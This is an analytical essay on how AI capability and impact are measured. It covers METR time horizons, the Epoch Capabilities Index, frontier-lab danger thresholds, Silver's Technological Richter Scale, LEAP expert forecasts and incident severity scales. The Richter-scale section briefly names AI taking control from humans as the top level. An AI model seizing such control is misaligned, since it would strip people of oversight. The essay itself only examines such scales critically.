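The trend in METR's time horizons is more secure than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different treatments of the human times, and the doubling time changed by at most 10 percent. But if the people METR hired were faster or slower than typical experts by as much as they differed from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

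Time horizons measure AI capability in hours of human work, but those hours are not equal units of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. A system therefore gets from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

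### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, deals with filled-up benchmarks by merging many of them. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, using a curve of this form:

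expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Epoch estimates all these values together, so a model rates highly if it scores well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if highly rated models do badly on it.

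The table gives an invented example with three models and three benchmarks, with a set at 0.1 throughout.

| Benchmark (difficulty) | Model 1 (130) | Model 2 (150) | Model 3 (170) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (120) | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Y (140) | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| Z (160) | 5% | 27% | 73% |

Suppose model 1 took only tests X and Y, model 2 only Y and Z, and model 3 only Z. Models 1 and 2 scored 27 and 73 percent on Y, which puts them 20 index points apart. The scores on Z put model 3 another 20 points above model 2. Model 3 is therefore 40 points above model 1, although they never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists the ability to compare such models as one of the index's main advantages.

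The top row shows saturation. Going from 130 to 150 adds 22 percentage points on benchmark X, but going from 150 to 170 adds only 4, because few questions are left to get right. Seismologists had the same problem when local magnitude stopped rising for large earthquakes. Epoch AI's index, which it calls "saturation-proof", avoids the problem only while someone keeps writing harder benchmarks. If two models scored 100 percent on all 41, Epoch could not tell which was better. Some other benchmarks are already nearly saturated. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* found that Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten benchmarks in a separate suite of 37.

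Epoch AI sets the scale of its capability index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and the medium setting of GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. The Epoch Brief of November 11, 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it the following week. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 174 does not mean a third more capability than 130. Epoch AI describes an index value as "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark.

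It is harder to say whether the steps are equal. Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) compares the index to IQ, where the size of each step depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. In Lewis's view, benchmark data can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If the index is only ordinal, it can't be used to measure the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's prominent finding that capabilities at Anthropic, measured in index points, have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. That finding assumes that a one-point gain represents as much progress at 170 as at 140. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect accelerations, so Lewis's objection applies to one of its intended uses.

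Combining benchmarks into a single number also assumes that they all measure roughly the same thing. Some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty fits both. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore estimates four abilities for each model. Scores also depend on which benchmarks are included. Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organization, the results are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

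### Early, repeatable and the same everywhere

These scales share the main advantages of earthquake magnitude, including early availability. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) to predict the longest 80 percent time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median answers of 3.4 and 3.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to the year-end forecasts. The forecasters could see this within weeks, long before anyone could have studied the model's effect on jobs.

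Other people can also check the results. METR publishes its data and analysis code, which Fithian and ErnestScribbler used to redo the calculations and find weak points. A score also doesn't depend on where the observer is. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same index value in a Nairobi hospital as in a Chicago law firm, even if the hospital has never used it.

The source of a capability score is less clear than the source of an earthquake, though. Testers usually run a model inside software that gives it tools and manages its work, and better software can raise the score without any change to the model. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with that gain to deciding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people use.

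A bigger difficulty is that the tests favor work a computer can check. Developers can train a model on tasks with a clear right answer far more easily than on tasks such as choosing a research direction. METR's November update therefore included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", an improvement on a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it. But METR has too few of these tasks to give a trend for judgment yet, as it can for coding.

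High scores do not guarantee satisfactory work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of its index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that time horizons extrapolated from the index are 33 times as long as those OpenAI has measured on its own staff's tasks, at 80 percent reliability, and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios depend on the extrapolation, and part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of work, since staff assign messier tasks than METR does.

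Seismologists eventually based magnitude on seismic moment, which they can calculate from the fault itself and convert to energy. AI capability has no equivalent. The nearest candidate is the number of calculations used to train a model, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ of them. This is a physical quantity that a developer can count before testing the model, but it only measures what went into the model. Better training methods get more capability from the same number of calculations, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than one above it. Human working time is closer to what people want to know, but it depends on which people METR hires and which tasks it gives them. Epoch's index combines different measures, much like a scale that joins local and surface-wave magnitudes, but no known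 physical quantity underlies them all.

### Danger thresholds

AI companies need to know when a model has become dangerous enough to require stronger protection, and none of the scales above shows this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework that sets thresholds for this. The table gives examples from the 2025 versions.

| Framework | Threshold | What the system can do | Harm that sets the level |
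|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High, biological and chemical | Give novices real help in making a known threat | Easier use of existing routes to severe harm |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | New routes to severe harm |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Weapons threshold for its ASL-3 protections | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Mass-casualty attacks |
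| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Cyber uplift level 1 | Give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No test of a model can measure such harm directly. Testers instead give the model questions about laboratory work, ask experts to probe it, or compare how well novices plan a task with and without its help. The company then has to judge whether the results mean that someone could cause harm on that scale.

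These scales are mixed because testers measure a cause, while the company defines the level by a possible effect. The link between the two depends on conditions outside the model. If every company that sells synthetic DNA screened its orders thoroughly, a model with the same test results would help an attacker less. Strictly speaking, its danger level should fall, although its capability would not have changed. The level could also rise without any new model, for example if attackers found a cheaper way to make a weapon.

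Judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold is hard. In 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them, though it had not confirmed this. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research comes closer to measuring effects, because a model reaches it only when people have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially. Anthropic's 2025 policy, by contrast, included a threshold for a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, whether or not anyone used it that way.

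Scales that mix capability with harm let a company attach an action to each level, as the colors of an earthquake alert do. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a system that reaches "High", and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". A score based only on capability would leave staff to decide what to do each time, and a measure based only on harm would come after an attack. But these levels are a poor record of how fast AI is improving. A company can move a threshold because it has learned more about attackers, and readers who see only the level cannot tell whether the model or the company's judgment changed.

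### AGI and transformative AI

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary, but nearly all describe what a system can do. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can take over essentially any work that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Forecasts often treat AGI and "transformative AI" as if they were the same event.

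Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the term "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He defined it as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because the definition specifies an effect rather than a capability, a system could be transformative without being AGI, for instance if it made drug discovery vastly faster but couldn't do unrelated tasks such as planning an event. AGI could also exist for years without transforming much, if it cost too much to run or governments restricted its use.

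The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI narrows that gap by including a cost limit. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

Even this detailed definition is hard to test, because testers would have to compare a system with strong professionals in hundreds of occupations. The institute avoids the problem by asking when more than half of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of that happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Panelists may base their votes partly on what they see AI doing in their own workplaces, in which case the vote would partly measure AI's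 effects instead of its capability.

Deciding when AI has become transformative would probably take longer. Economic historians now estimate that output per person in Britain grew by well under 1 percent a year in the early decades of the industrial revolution. Britain kept no national accounts in 1800, but even if it had, a forecaster would have found little sign in them that the steam engine had changed the world.

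## What does the Technological Richter Scale measure?

Nate Silver, an American statistician best known for forecasting elections, compared AI with older technologies such as electricity and the printing press in his book *On the Edge* (2024). He rated technologies from 1 to 10 by their importance to society on what he called the Technological Richter Scale (TRS). Silver grades technologies by what they did to people, so despite its name, the TRS is closer to the Mercalli scale, which measures an earthquake's felt effects, than to the Richter scale, which measures its magnitude.

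### The ten levels

The table condenses Silver's descriptions, which Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes at length.

| Level | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | An idea that somebody uses but never spreads | A family's better way to brine a chicken |
| 3 | An idea that enters the official record | A patent or prototype |
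| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | – |
| 5 | A commercial success that is important in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos, a leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | A contender for technology of the year, disruptive in its field | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade that measurably affects daily life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
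| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disruptive throughout society | Automobiles, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | A technology that starts a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humans' dominant position |

From level 4 upward, the descriptions are all about consequences, such as whether somebody buys the invention, whether it disrupts a field, or whether it changes how people live. None of them covers what the technology can do when tested, so a brilliant machine that nobody used would stay at level 3.

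Intensity scales also grade consequences, but for one place at a time, whereas Silver gives each technology one grade for the whole world. He gives electricity an 8 even though hundreds of millions of people still have none at home. When he justifies the 9 for nuclear weapons, he admits that their effect on daily life isn't obvious to people protected by a superpower, and adds that someone in Ukraine might feel differently. A seismologist would assign different intensities to Ukraine and to a protected country. A single worldwide grade for the 2011 Christchurch earthquake would combine a badly damaged city with all the places where nobody felt anything.

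### Tenfold steps and rare high levels

Silver says he borrows two features from Richter's scale. The scale is logarithmic, so a magnitude 7 earthquake is ten times as powerful as a 6, and larger earthquakes are rarer, so 6s occur about ten times as often as 7s. The tenfold increase in power is correct for the amplitude of the waves, but the energy released increases about 32-fold.

The claim about rarity comes from the Gutenberg-Richter law, which Richter and his colleague Beno Gutenberg worked out in the 1940s:

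log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes per year with magnitude M or higher, a depends on how active the region is, and b is how fast the numbers fall as magnitude rises. In most regions b is close to 1, so there are about a tenth as many earthquakes with each step up in magnitude. Worldwide, a is roughly 8.2, which gives about 160 earthquakes a year of magnitude 6 or higher, 16 of magnitude 7 or higher and between one and two of magnitude 8 or higher. Seismologists record about 150, 16 and one a year.

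Seismologists discovered that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. They measure each magnitude from instruments and count the earthquakes afterward, so b, the exponent that sets this rate, could have turned out to be 0.5 or 2 rather than about 1. Silver builds rarity into his definitions, since a 6 is a contender for technology of the year, a 7 for the decade and an 8 for the century. The 7s are therefore bound to be about ten times as rare as the 6s, and counting them cannot test whether the earthquake pattern also holds for technologies.

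Rarity is also a poor guide to impact because the pace of invention changes. The most important technologies of the eleventh and twentieth centuries each count as the technology of their century, but they need not have changed the world equally. Silver's three examples at level 8 all spread within about the past 150 years, which is more than one per century.

The two features are also hard to reconcile. If each level has ten times the impact of the one below and is ten times as rare, a typical century produces one 8, ten 7s and a hundred 6s, and each group has the same total impact. A hundred inventions like Post-it notes and the VCR would together matter as much as electricity. That is implausible, so the steps in impact are probably larger than tenfold, at least near the top. Earthquakes don't have this problem, because the energy released by each earthquake increases faster with magnitude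 than the number of earthquakes decreases, so the few largest release most of the energy.

### Blockchain against the microwave oven

Silver placed blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s. Mowshowitz objected that it doesn't belong with credit cards and mobile phones, and that it matters less than the microwave oven, which Silver rates a 6. He then asked readers to choose between blockchain and various 6s. Blockchain lost so badly that he moved it down to a low 6 at best. Microwave ovens lost heavily to the 7s. Electricity beat the internet and automobiles, although Silver rates all three as 8s.

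Like Friedrich Mohs's scratch test for minerals, these polls can produce a ranking but can't show how far apart the items are. Electricity could win every vote against the internet whether it was twice as important or a hundred times as important. Mowshowitz's readers are also not a representative sample, though they may know more about technology than most people.

Mowshowitz also tried measuring impact in dollars. He cites a rough estimate by Claude that microwave ovens have saved people time worth $4.5 trillion, compared with a total market value of about $2 trillion for all cryptocurrencies. The estimate allows a test of Silver's tenfold steps. If a 6 is worth $4.5 trillion, a 7 is worth $45 trillion and an 8 is worth $450 trillion, or about four years of the world's current economic output. An economist could argue over whether that is too little for electricity, whereas a score of 8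 alone gives no amount to dispute. The result would depend on the date, however, because older technologies have had longer to save people time.

### Rating effects that have not happened yet

Silver's levels don't include a date, so it is unclear whether a grade covers a technology's effects so far or all the effects it will ever have. Mowshowitz included future effects when he rated AI. When the best models were of GPT-4's generation, he argued that an 8.0 was "already baked in" even without major improvements, because falling costs and better software would spread the use of existing models. He expected about 8.5 after counting the improvements he was confident of. He accepted that AI had not yet had as much impact as the technologies in the 7s, but thought it inevitably would if civilization carried on more or less normally.

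He may well be right, but an 8.0 on this basis is a forecast. Someone rating AI by its effects at the time might have given it a 6 and agreed with him about everything. His readers were less sure about the future than he was. When he asked on Twitter how advanced models would have to become for AI to be at least as big as the internet, only 45 percent agreed that models one generation ahead would be enough.

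Silver rates nuclear weapons a 9 partly "in expected-value terms", because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity. His rating therefore counts a catastrophe that has not happened, weighted by its probability, much as astronomers multiply an asteroid's chance of impact by its energy. But astronomers publish the probability and date of the possible impact next to the rating. A reader who sees only a 9 cannot tell whether it reflects changes people have lived through, like those from agriculture, or a risk.

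Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI uses the top of the scale to name a kind of technology. In Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, he describes "Richter 10.0 AI", which would have three parts:

- AI systems that can do nearly anything people can, at least as fast and as well, including work that needs judgment and taste
- robots that can do roughly the same for physical work
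- advances in materials and manufacturing that let people do more in the physical world with less harm to the environment

He thinks there is a strong case that people will create this within 50 years, but he doubts predictions that AI will revolutionize the world in the next few years.

All three parts are capabilities, although the 10.0 is a grade for effects. Newman accepts that regulation, worries about jobs and economic bottlenecks will slow AI's effects, but thinks that sufficiently adaptable AI will eventually get around them. His illustration is a fleet of ten thousand robots that land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055. They double their number every year for a decade and then every six months, reaching about ten trillion by 2075. The example is deliberately extreme, and it works by removing the people and institutions, such as workers and permit offices, that determine how strongly anyone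 on Earth feels a new technology. Testers could one day check whether the three parts exist, but the claim that they would amount to a 10 is a separate prediction.

### The forecasting panel's question

The most systematic use of the TRS is in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, which drew on 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organizations, as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

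In the first round, in summer 2025, the institute asked for the probability that AI would reach each level of "net impact on human society" by the end of 2040, compared with past technologies. It dropped levels 1 to 4 and gave the rest simpler labels, from technology of the month at level 5 to an "epoch-defining event" at level 10. It also changed some of the examples, adding the Industrial Revolution to level 9 and removing the internet, perhaps the most natural comparison for AI, from level 8.

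The institute told panelists that it would never resolve the Technological Richter Scale (TRS) question, because it is "inherently subjective". It offered ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful explanations, rather than for accuracy. By contrast, events can resolve LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, so panelists can already compare their forecasts with an event. A single proof does not show that 10 percent was too low, but the institute can use it to score the forecasts, whereas no event can be used to score the TRS answers.

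The written explanations suggest that panelists would disagree even about AI's current level. Many of those who expected a large impact thought AI had already reached level 7, and some made a case for 8, citing its effects on geopolitics, energy demand, education and medical research. Those who expected a smaller impact often put current AI at 5 or 6. These ratings differ by up to three levels, or a factor of a thousand if each step is tenfold. By comparison, when Charles Richter tested his magnitude scale on recordings of one earthquake from six stations, the results differed by less than half a unit.

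Panelists also disagreed about how quickly society would change. Skeptics pointed to bottlenecks such as energy and chip production, and one wrote that computers took about 25 years to have a large effect. Optimists replied that people were adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies. A TRS forecast therefore combines a guess about what AI will be able to do with a guess about how far and how fast it will spread, so two people can give the same level for opposite reasons.

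### What changed in nine months

The announcement *Introducing LEAP* reports that in 2025 experts gave AI, on average, a 63 percent chance of reaching level 8 or higher by 2040, while the public gave it 43 percent. For level 9 or higher, Murphy and colleagues report 32 percent for experts and 22 percent for the public. Superforecasters were in between.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Experts now gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10, or 70 percent in total for level 8 or higher. Superforecasters gave almost the same chances of 34, 23 and 8.5 percent. The public remained more cautious. The institute also calculated the average level each group expected, based on the people who answered both times.

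| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The level that people considered most likely also rose. The share of experts who favored level 8 went from 38 to 53 percent. Superforecasters had most often chosen level 7, with 38 percent, but now most often chose level 8, with 43 percent.

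On the second forecast, 74 percent of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15 percent went up by more than a level, and 11 percent went down by more than a level. Some of those who moved more than a level must have learned something, and others may have read the levels differently the second time. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), suggests that questioning the same panel repeatedly may help researchers separate real changes of mind from noise and find out which experts update best. But the TRS question will never have an outcome to compare forecasts with, so it can't show which experts update best.

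### Averaging the levels

The mean levels in the table treat the scale's steps as equal, but the TRS is ordinal at best. If the steps are tenfold, averaging levels can hide large differences in expected impact. Suppose one forecaster is certain that AI will be an 8, and another thinks a 7 and a 9 are equally likely. Both have a mean level of 8. If an 8 has an impact of 100 units, then a 7 has 10 and a 9 has 1,000. The first forecaster expects 100 units, while the second expects 505, the average of 10 and 1,000, which is about five times as much.

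The same calculation changes how to interpret the 2026 forecasts. The table weights the experts' probabilities by impact, with each step on the scale representing ten times the impact of the step below and the impact of an 8 set at 1.

| Level | Experts' probability | Impact | Probability × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | 30% | 0.1 or less | 0.03 or less |
| 8 | 35% | 1 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 24% | 10 | 2.4 |
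| 10 | 11% | 100 | 11 |

The expected impact is about 13.8 times that of a level 8, which corresponds to a level of 9.1, about one level above the experts' mean of 8.06. Level 10 contributes about 80 percent of the expected impact. By this calculation, the 11 percent probability that experts gave to level 10 matters far more than whether AI is more like electricity or credit cards, and this is not visible from the mean alone.

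But the result depends heavily on the size of the steps, which nobody has measured. For the forecaster split between 7 and 9, the expected impact is 1.25 times that of an 8 if each step doubles the impact, about five times if each step is tenfold, and 16 times if each step is 32-fold, as for earthquake energy. The safest way to report such forecasts is to give the probability of reaching each level or higher, as the institute also does, because a statement like "a 70 percent chance of at least an 8" doesn't depend on how far apart the levels are.

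### Net and gross impact

The institute's phrase "net impact" is also a problem, because Silver doesn't subtract harm from benefit. Nuclear weapons are a 9 because of the damage they could do. Level 10 covers AI taking control from humans, which most people would presumably count as a loss. These levels only make sense as gross impact, the total change in any direction, so Silver needed a separate chart to show how good or bad AI might be at each level. According to Mowshowitz, that chart put the odds of a good or a bad outcome at level 10 at 50-50, which he considered too hopeful.

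Net and gross impact can differ greatly. Suppose an AI system saves hospitals $100 billion a year and also helps criminals steal $90 billion. Its net impact is $10 billion, and its gross impact is $190 billion, or 19 times as much. On a scale with tenfold steps, the gross figure is about 1.3 levels higher. A panelist who took "net" literally might give a low level to an AI that cured and killed people on a vast scale, while another who followed Silver's examples would give it a 9 or 10. The results don't show how many panelists used each interpretation.

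Whether the impact is good or bad is easier to ask about separately. In the 2026 round, the institute also asked whether AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. Among experts, 57.5 percent expected a somewhat or very positive impact, compared with 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 42 percent of the public. Even these answers combine different kinds of gains and losses. Almost 73 percent of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68 percent thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other.

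The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked about harms and benefits in separate survey rounds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers harms such as cybercrime and mass deaths. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from the next round, covers possible benefits, including longer lives and more wealth. Respondents who expect both large harms and large benefits can report both, which a single net figure does not allow.

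### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP's first round also included a question about the cause. It described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, with instructions to consider "the development of AI capabilities, not adoption". A capability counts if some system has it, even if regulation or custom prevents people from using it. The system must be about as reliable as human professionals were in 2025 and cost no more than paying a professional for the time the task would take them.

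| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can do better |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Rapid, incremental advances alongside human assistants | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
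| Household robots | Make coffee in some modern homes, slowly and with some guidance | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

On average, experts put 23 percent on the rapid scenario and 28 percent on the slow one, leaving about half for the moderate one. Superforecasters put 14 percent on the rapid scenario and the public 26 percent. So the public expected slightly more capability than the experts did but much less impact on the TRS. These views are consistent if people think AI will be very capable but will change their lives less than experts suppose. The comparison is weak, though, because one question is about 2030 and the other about 2040, and because it is unclear what the scenario percentages mean.

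Nobody can measure objectively which scenario has come true, so the institute plans to score this question by polling the panel in December 2030. It asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match. But its report first presented the answers as probabilities, and described the average expert as seeing "a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

Yarrow, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election model may predict that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote and has an 80 percent chance of winning. In one of Yarrow's examples, researchers ask forecasters what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The true figure will be close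 to 0 or 100, because volcanologists will agree on whether it has erupted. A forecaster who thinks an eruption is about as likely as not therefore has no obvious answer to give.

The wording can lead panelists who disagree about the future of AI to give the same forecast. Murphy and colleagues score single-number forecasts by squared error, which rewards forecasters for giving the average result they expect. For example, one panelist might think rapid progress has a 10 percent chance. She expects 80 percent of the panel to recognize it if it happens, and 15 percent to choose it anyway if it doesn't. Her best answer is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 15, or 21.5 percent. Another panelist might think rapid progress is 2.5 times as likely, at 25 percent. He also expects 80 percent to recognize it, but only 2 percent to choose it wrongly, so his best answer is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 2, which is also 21.5 percent.

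One of the report's authors defended the design in reply. Asking people to predict a group's judgment is an established way to reward careful forecasts when no objective answer will exist. The author argued that the results could still be read as probabilities that a scenario would be the best match, but agreed that the report should have included the words "best match". But one panelist, who had also cited the results as probabilities, admitted misreading the question and called this decent evidence that it was too confusing to be useful.

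Yarrow originally complained that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, and that panelists could not choose anything slower. Offering it as the minimum could have pulled their answers upward. The author replied that "best match" covers any slower outcome, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, a view others in the discussion found astonishing. Small changes in wording have moved forecasts before. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI that could do all human work was 2047 when the question used the word "tasks" and 2116 when it used "occupations". The institute has not published a version of its own question with a lower minimum, so the size of any effect here is unknown.

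By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but it doesn't show what the experts' own beliefs about AI in 2030 were. To learn that, the institute would have to ask each expert directly for a probability and use the prediction about the panel only for scoring.

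## How are harms from single AI incidents graded?

A single AI incident has a date, victims and sometimes a sum of money, while forecasts of AI's overall impact may never be verified. In early 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong sent $25.6 million to fraudsters after a video call with AI-generated copies of colleagues. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the scam among several high-profile harms from such systems. The loss ranks third of five levels ("substantial") on one severity scale and lowest of six ("marginal but non-trivial") on another.

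Both scales grade harm, so they measure effects, not the AI system's capability. Unlike earthquake intensity, they give one grade to the whole incident instead of one for each place.

### The MIT tracker

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reports, many of them news stories, about harm involving AI. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that classifies 1,600 of these incidents. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, each incident gets a grade from negligible to catastrophic for each of 13 kinds of harm. The original ten come from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*:

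- physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss and environmental damage
- toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, and harm to human and civil rights, democratic norms and privacy

The tracker's team later added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know and believe) and child sexual exploitation.

A language model grades the harms. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes his tool, which first prompts the model to summarize the reports and list the harms. It then prompts the model to rate severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. In spot checks, about a fifth of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's, and these differences were more common for kinds of harm without numerical criteria. The tracker's team now reports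 that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

The research group MIT FutureTech publishes a version of the scale with its anchors in full. The table condenses four of the ten kinds.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | A contained breach of basic data at most | Minor violations at most |
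| 2, Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Up to 1,000 people's data | Election interference |
| 3, Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Up to 1 million people's data | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Over 1 million people's data | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5, Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state | Global democratic collapse |

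The middle levels for financial loss each cover a hundredfold range, but a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion has no level. Level 4 for physical harm runs from 100 deaths to a million, so a plane crash and a major war can get the same grade. Election interference counts as "minor", which many voters would dispute.

Mylius's scale ranks privacy breaches only against other privacy breaches, so an incident gets a separate grade in each category, and he does not claim that a level in one category equals the same level in another. Users want a single number, however, and one of the tracker's own charts sorts incidents by their highest rating in any category (MIT AI Risk Initiative offers it as a ready-made setting). That treats all level 4s as equally bad. If equal levels were equally bad, the scale would imply a price for a life, and that price would vary by level. One death would match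 a loss of $1 million at the bottom of level 3, while a million deaths would match $100 billion at the bottom of level 5, or only $100,000 each. PAGER's earthquake alerts also use the higher of two grades, but there equal grades only have to correspond to the same amount of help needed.

The number of incidents at each level is also a poor measure of risk. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that reports can increase because AI does more harm per use, because more people use it, or because the press covers incidents more. Driverless cars are a rare case where researchers can separate these causes, because California requires companies to report collisions and has records of the miles driven.

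### What experts meant by "catastrophic"

The FutureTech version was written for a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. For each of 24 risks, panelists divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they were to use the highest level.

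Assuming no additional safety measures, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest chance, at 21.5 percent. Catastrophic harm, level 5 on the scale, covers a million deaths but also damage of $100 billion or more. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005 and killed well over a thousand people, so on this scale it was catastrophic for property and severe for deaths. One expert may have put points on level 5 for a loss as large as Katrina's, and another for the end of democracy.

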